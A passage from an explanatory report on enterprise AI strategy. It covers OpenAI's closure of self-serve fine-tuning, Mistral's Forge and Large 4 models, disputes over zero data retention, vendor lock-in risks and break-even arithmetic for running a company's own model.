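Other customers suspected a shortage of computing power. One developer on OpenAI's forum guessed that fine-tuning might return once the company's new data centres had processors to spare, and another, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the closure was a way to save money. The suspicion is technically plausible, because a vendor can process requests together when thousands of customers use the same model, while a tuned model with few users can leave expensive processors partly idle. Mensch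 said in June that chips and memory were in short supply across the industry, though he also sells computing power. But OpenAI is keeping existing tuned models online, so the closure frees little of that capacity at first.

Fine-tuning was probably one of several developer products that OpenAI no longer wanted to maintain. On 3 June 2026 the company announced that it was also closing Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and its Evals platform, which customers used to test models. Better instruction-following would not explain the Evals closure, because customers still need tests. Five days after the announcement, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was reorganising and shifting resources to compete for business customers.

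The decision is therefore good evidence that many companies don't need light tuning of an older model. It is weak evidence about whether they need continued pretraining or long reinforcement learning, because the self-serve product did not offer these at the scale Cursor and Thomson Reuters used.

Drew Breunig, in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), sees a risk in relying on the newest general models instead. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Breunig argues that the large laboratories concentrate on a few uses and train their models to suit their own harnesses, which makes the models less general. In the outside tests of Cursor's Composer, Claude and GPT scored higher in their developers' software than in Cursor's, which fits this argument. A rented model may work poorly in a harness that a company builds itself, and OpenAI's customers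 will soon be unable to correct this by fine-tuning.

### What large customers can still buy

OpenAI also trained models for individual customers through its Custom Model programme, in which its researchers worked with the customer's staff. For SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, the researchers and the company's staff fine-tuned GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The fine-tuned model's satisfaction score was 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the untuned GPT-4.

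Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, received the programme's deepest training. It had tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning before OpenAI trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law and other legal material. Lawyers preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. So deeper training helped in 2024, but customers choosing a model now have much better alternatives than GPT-4.

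OpenAI's closure notices cover the self-serve platform and do not mention the Custom Model programme. A very large customer may still be able to negotiate a custom model, but OpenAI has not published current terms.

Google still sells managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and companies can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to Sawers. The article doesn't say which versions they can tune, and a service limited to old models would leave customers with the same poor choice as OpenAI's did. Patience wrote in March that Mistral had to prove that Forge gives better accuracy in specialised fields than tuned versions of GPT or Gemini, at a similar or lower cost. Within two months, tuned GPT was no longer an option for new customers.

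Self-serve fine-tuning was a middle option between renting a general model and running one's own. The customer supplied the examples, but OpenAI kept the weights and ran the model. Voss thinks companies have now split into two groups. A few, such as Cursor, train their models continuously with specialist staff, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't change. The factory doesn't have to join either group, because it can still attach a LoRA adapter to an open-weight model.

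Mensch wants more companies to move to open models. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he warned that vendors of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with those customers. It also notes that this argument leads to Mistral's own products. The newsletter aicentral reads Forge as a bet that companies will need to own the models behind agents in operational roles. Both arguments are about control, so they would apply even if a general model already knew everything about the business.

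### What Mistral built after Forge

At Davos in January 2026, Mensch argued that the value of AI lies in customisation and control, not in the model itself, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026). Mistral nevertheless merged its own specialised models into a general one. On 16 March, the day before it announced Forge, it released Small 4, which combined its separate models for reasoning, images and coding. Mistral said users would no longer have to choose between them.

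Mistral's next products connected general models to companies' files and software. In April, it opened a preview of Workflows, which automates business processes. In May, it introduced reusable connectors to company data, with controls that let a person approve an agent's actions.

Also in May, Mistral renamed its chatbot, Le Chat, as Vibe. According to Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026), the new product can work through an inbox, do research and draft documents. It runs on Mistral Medium 3.5, a general model with 128 billion weights. Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe* lists three modes, including Vibe Chat, which still offers the old turn-by-turn conversation. The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands Le Chat as Vibe* called the change "more merger than relaunch", because Le Chat had already gained research tools, memory and MCP connections over the previous year.

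Mistral did expand its specialised work. According to Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), it is helping BMW build models that reason over engineering data, for uses such as crash simulation, and has started working with ASML on designing high-performance parts. These are problems in physics and engineering that ordinary text does not cover well.

On 6 October 2026, Mistral launched Large 4, a general model with a trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors. Training took about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That is roughly 5.5 million processor-hours, more than eight times as many as BloombergGPT's successful run used, and on much faster processors. Mistral trained the model for another three weeks, which improved its coding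 and cyber defence scores, and then released the weights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Mistral presents this one model as the best open model for cybersecurity, finance and law, which are among the specialised fields where analysts expected custom training to be worthwhile. In a blind test of coding quality, paid annotators gave it 3.74 out of 5, ahead of three Chinese open models but behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. Mistral left the newer Opus 5.5 out of that test.

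Mistral trained Large 4 with the same software that it offers through Forge, and it plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4. This plan fits the evidence from C3 AI, whose specialist models improved each time the company started from a stronger base. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, when others proposed that Europe stop building frontier models, Mensch warned that it would be left with "leftovers". He would have no reason to fear this if Mistral thought general models were finished.

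Mistral's advice to ordinary customers has also moved closer to its competitors'. When Mistral launched Forge, its head of product stressed the problems that MCP servers would not solve. By November, Mistral was telling users of Studio, its platform for business applications, to start with a model such as Large 4 and connect it to their data "through connectors and MCP servers". Studio's agents can also load skills that describe how a customer's teams work.

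The seven companies that Mistral names as using Studio in production include the banks BNP Paribas and ABANCA and the shipping company CMA CGM. None of the seven was among the six early customers of Forge. CMA CGM's head of AI says that each newly automated process now takes weeks to prepare for use instead of months. Alten, an engineering consultancy on the list, says that most industrial AI projects still stall at the pilot stage, and it recommends agents and workflows as the remedy. Mistral chose these testimonials, so they are better evidence of what it wants to sell than of how well Studio works.

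In the CNBC interview, Mensch described companies that build models from their own data as "maybe quite advanced". He said most business customers want services they can use to build applications. He also described a sequence in which companies first deploy agents, then record the agents' output and use it to train more efficient models. Another reason to customise, he said, is that it lets a company run its own model on smaller hardware. In both cases, training makes a working system cheaper to run. Following this sequence, the press factory could let a general agent write control scripts for a year, keep the ones that passed in the simulator, and train a small model on them only if the agent had become too slow or expensive.

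### What companies use now

No recent survey seems to show how companies' use of AI is split among rented general models, open-weight models and custom-trained ones. The available figures come from individual vendors and small studies, and they mostly suggest that companies use general models more than the alternatives.

According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), it had more than 7 million ChatGPT workplace seats in December 2025. Seats in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had grown about ninefold in a year. A seat is a licence for one employee, so these figures leave out companies that use OpenAI's models through their own software.

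Many of these employees use what OpenAI calls custom GPTs. The name is misleading, because a custom GPT is a general model with saved instructions, files and connections to other software, and it runs on the same weights everyone else uses. OpenAI reported in 2025 that employees of BBVA, a Spanish bank with more than 125,000 staff, had made over 2,900 custom GPTs in five months. Most companies could not train that many models in that time, let alone keep them up to date.

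The best figure for agents that companies build themselves still comes from Berkeley and IBM researchers, who found that 70 percent of the deployed systems they studied ran on untuned models. That figure doesn't separate rented models from open-weight ones. The other 30 percent weren't necessarily custom-trained in the sense that Forge's customers would mean, since even a short round of fine-tuning would put a system in that group.

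A company that has trained its own model may still use it sparingly, as Thomson Reuters does. The newsletter aicentral, which argues that companies should own their models, concedes that most business systems run on "rented intelligence, and most of them work".

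## Control over data, dependence on a vendor, and cost

A company can have good reasons to own a model even if a vendor's model answers its questions equally well. It may want to keep confidential text off the vendor's servers, avoid losing access to the model, or spend less. In 2026, a change in Anthropic's rules on storing customers' data made confidentiality an urgent concern for many large companies.

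### The dispute over zero data retention

Each prompt to a rented model goes to the vendor's servers, along with any contracts or manual pages that a search has added to it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor stores neither the prompt nor the response after processing the request. ZDR is not the default. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, unless it has approved a customer for an exemption.

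Anthropic had similar agreements with some customers. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted version, Mythos 5, and began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic's staff can read stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after software flags possible harm, and a log records every access.

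The rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes. A bank with such an agreement could either let its data be stored or stay with older Claude models, which kept their previous terms.

An adviser told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and the software company Palantir warned businesses that the leading AI laboratories could absorb their know-how. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that customers "pay for intelligence twice", with money and with the knowledge they reveal. He had a commercial interest in the warning, because Microsoft was using these fears to promote isolated cloud services and its own AI products, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model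 use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026).

Reuters reports that three companies restricted or set conditions on their use of Anthropic's models. Nvidia limited them to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the models through its own software.

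Both vendors say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. They do collect metadata about how customers use their products, and *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware) notes that it is hard to find out exactly what the metadata contains. Reuters mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem, but it reports no case of a company's secrets reaching a competitor.

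OpenAI saw a chance to win customers and renewed its promise of zero data retention in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays on machines the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a short signal about the type of risk.

Anthropic responded with a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Software sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this. While Anthropic introduces the system, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications, but *Covered Models* states that Anthropic may change or withdraw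 this temporary arrangement.

These offers remove much of the original objection, but customers still depend on terms that a vendor can change. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers by giving written notice. ZDR also doesn't cover everything a customer uploads. If a company builds its retrieval system on OpenAI's hosted document index, OpenAI may keep the documents until the company deletes them. The press factory could avoid this by keeping the index on its own machines and sending OpenAI only the passages needed for each question.

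### Four meanings of "own your AI"

Keeping the index in-house is the most modest of four choices that people describe as owning AI:

1. **Keeping data in-house.** The company stores its documents, search index and logs on systems it controls, but sends prompts to a rented model.
2. **Running an open-weight model unchanged.** The company downloads the model, so prompts don't have to leave its machines.
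3. **Fine-tuning the model.** The company also trains it on examples of the work it wants done.
4. **Training the model deeply.** The company uses continued pretraining, long reinforcement learning or both.

The table shows which worries each choice settles, assuming that the company runs any open-weight model on its own machines.

| Worry | Data in-house, rented model | Unchanged open-weight model | Fine-tuned model | Deeply trained model |
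|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor stores or reads prompts | Partly, by contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign government cuts off the service | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor changes or retires the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model lacks a private skill | No | No | Sometimes | More often |
| Competitors can use the same model | No | No | Partly | Partly |

A company can resolve the first three worries by using an open-weight model unchanged, and training the model adds no further protection. A company that downloads one of Nvidia's Nemotron models can keep its prompts as private as Nvidia can. Forge's on-premises option protects a customer's training data, but a company that doesn't train a model doesn't need to assemble that data. Training on confidential documents also limits who may use the model.

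A company that can't run a large model itself can pay another company to host one. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announced in August 2026 that customers could choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, although Mistral's terms allow limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral also began hosting GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so European customers can use it without sending prompts to Z.ai.

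OpenAI also offers regional storage, with a 10 percent surcharge for newer models, but this doesn't always include regional processing. For example, it can store a British company's data in the United Kingdom but doesn't guarantee that it will process the company's requests there.

Mistral says that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and clouds. Use of open-weight models is growing elsewhere too. Their share of companies' token traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November, according to an index published by the data company Databricks (Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). A few very heavy users could account for much of that rise. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer said that clients were very interested in open-weight models but that he didn't yet see them "at scale" (Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires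 on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

The main drawbacks of running an open model are the extra work and, in some fields, weaker results. Forlini notes that open models may not match the best rented ones at coding or financial analysis. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. According to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, Meta released an open-weight model in October that has 816 billion weights and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Serving thousands of employees at once would take far more hardware.

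News reports often don't distinguish between the four choices. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) gives Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan as examples of companies that have built proprietary AI systems. Such a system could be a model the company trained or software built around a rented model, and the description alone doesn't show which one JPMorgan has.

PYMNTS reports that Morgan Stanley fine-tuned a tool called DevGen.AI on its own code. The tool turns programs in old languages such as Cobol into plain English specifications, which developers use to rewrite them. The bank can hold the model's weights itself if it tuned an open-weight model, but the vendor probably holds them if the model was rented. The bank estimates that DevGen.AI has saved its 15,000 developers 280,000 hours, or about 19 hours each, but that doesn't show how much of the saving came from fine-tuning.

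### When a vendor changes or withdraws a model

Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that companies had built products on closed models and then had their systems crash when a new version gave longer answers than the previous one. At the factory, maintenance software that expects only a part number may reject an order if the new model adds an explanation.

Vendors reduce the risk of unexpected model changes by selling dated versions that stay the same, which gives customers time to test a new version before they switch. But customers can use a dated version only until the vendor retires it. A company that uses an open-weight model decides when to switch, and can keep an old version as long as it has machines to run it.

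A government order caused the most abrupt interruption of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the country. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

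A company could have kept working through those weeks if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines or could switch quickly to another rented model, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's older ones. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) argues that the real danger is being unable to leave a single provider, and cites a finding that 37 percent of enterprises ran five or more models.

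A company needs good tests to switch models safely. Peter Leeb, an executive at Veritone, writes in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI requires flexible orchestration over risky model lock-in* that companies should keep comparing models on their own data so they can switch whenever a better one appears. The advice is sound for any company that depends on one model, though Veritone sells software for managing many. The factory could keep a hundred questions with known answers and run them on a backup model every month.

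A custom-trained model creates its own dependencies. At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's models, though Mistral planned to support others. A company that used Forge to avoid relying on OpenAI could therefore come to depend on Mistral for the base model, the training software and perhaps the researchers who know how to use it. If Mistral raised its licence fee, the company might be able to keep running its existing model, but it would need another way to retrain each time it moved to a newer base model.

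To reduce this risk, a company can insist on receiving everything it needs to continue elsewhere. Oumi, a start-up that sells automated training, lets customers export the model's weights, the training data and the exact training recipe, according to PYMNTS. The company still needs someone who can use them, and skilled staff are hard to keep. Even Mistral lost a co-founder who had helped train several of its models to Elon Musk's company xAI shortly before Forge's launch.

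### How many tokens make a model pay

A company that rents a model pays for every token, whereas much of the cost of running its own model is fixed. If its own model saves s dollars per million tokens and costs F dollars a month in upkeep, it breaks even at F/s million tokens a month.

Suppose a custom model saves $4 per million tokens and costs $100,000 a month to maintain. It would break even at 25 billion tokens a month. At 2 billion, it would save only $8,000 on tokens, leaving the company $92,000 a month worse off.

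Current list prices give a larger saving. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If nine-tenths of the tokens are input, the average is $14 per million. Suppose a company's own model costs $2 per million tokens to run, on top of the fixed upkeep. Renting would then cost seven times as much per token, within the five to ten times that Oumi claims. The company would save $12 per million tokens and break even at 8.3 billion tokens a month.

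However, agents reread much of the same text at each step, and Anthropic cut its price for reused text by 75 percent. Suppose reused text now costs $2.50 per million tokens and makes up 60 percent of tokens, with new input at 30 percent and output at 10 percent. The average rental price then falls to $9.50 per million tokens, and the saving falls to $7.50.

Retraining adds to the fixed cost. The last training run for Thomson Reuters' large model cost nearly $450,000 in computing, so two such runs a year would add about $75,000 a month. A smaller model would cost less to retrain.

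| Illustration | Saving per million tokens | Fixed cost per month | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $4.00 | $100,000 | 25 billion tokens |
| Fable 5.1 list prices | $12.00 | $100,000 | 8.3 billion tokens |
| List prices with reused text | $7.50 | $100,000 | 13.3 billion tokens |
| Reused text and two retraining runs a year | $7.50 | $175,000 | 23.3 billion tokens |

Some companies far exceed all these thresholds. The American phone company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 percent within a year. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company plans to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat.

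Whether a company could save money with its own model can change within months. In January 2026, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, or $83,000 a month. With upkeep of $100,000 a month, its own model could not have saved money even if the tokens had been free. By July, Tinder was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has started sending some requests to open-weight models.

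Falling prices can also weaken the case for owning a model. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI are helping customers as well. Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what the laboratories charge without winning much of the market. A company may therefore benefit from open-weight models even if it keeps paying a laboratory to use its models.

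Most of the savings in the table come from switching away from an expensive rented model, which a company can do without training anything. Training reduces the cost further only if it lets a smaller model do the same work. If the smaller model costs $0.50 per million tokens and an unchanged open-weight model costs $2, training saves $1.50 per million tokens. If retraining costs $75,000 a month, the company would have to process 50 billion tokens a month for that saving to cover it. If retraining costs $15,000 a month, it would have to process 10 billion.

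For companies with less traffic, better answers matter more than cheaper tokens. Suppose a company uses 2 billion tokens a month on 40,000 tasks. In the table's last example, it would save $15,000 on tokens and pay $175,000 in fixed costs, a shortfall of $160,000, or $4 per task. If its experts' time costs $80 an hour, the trained model has to save them three more minutes per task than the best rented model to break even. If correcting the trained model's mistakes instead adds three minutes per task, the shortfall doubles.

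The press factory might need only 500 control scripts a month. To cover fixed costs of $175,000, a trained model would have to save more than four hours of an engineer's time on each script. A small model with a LoRA adapter that cost $5,000 a month to maintain would have to save about seven minutes.
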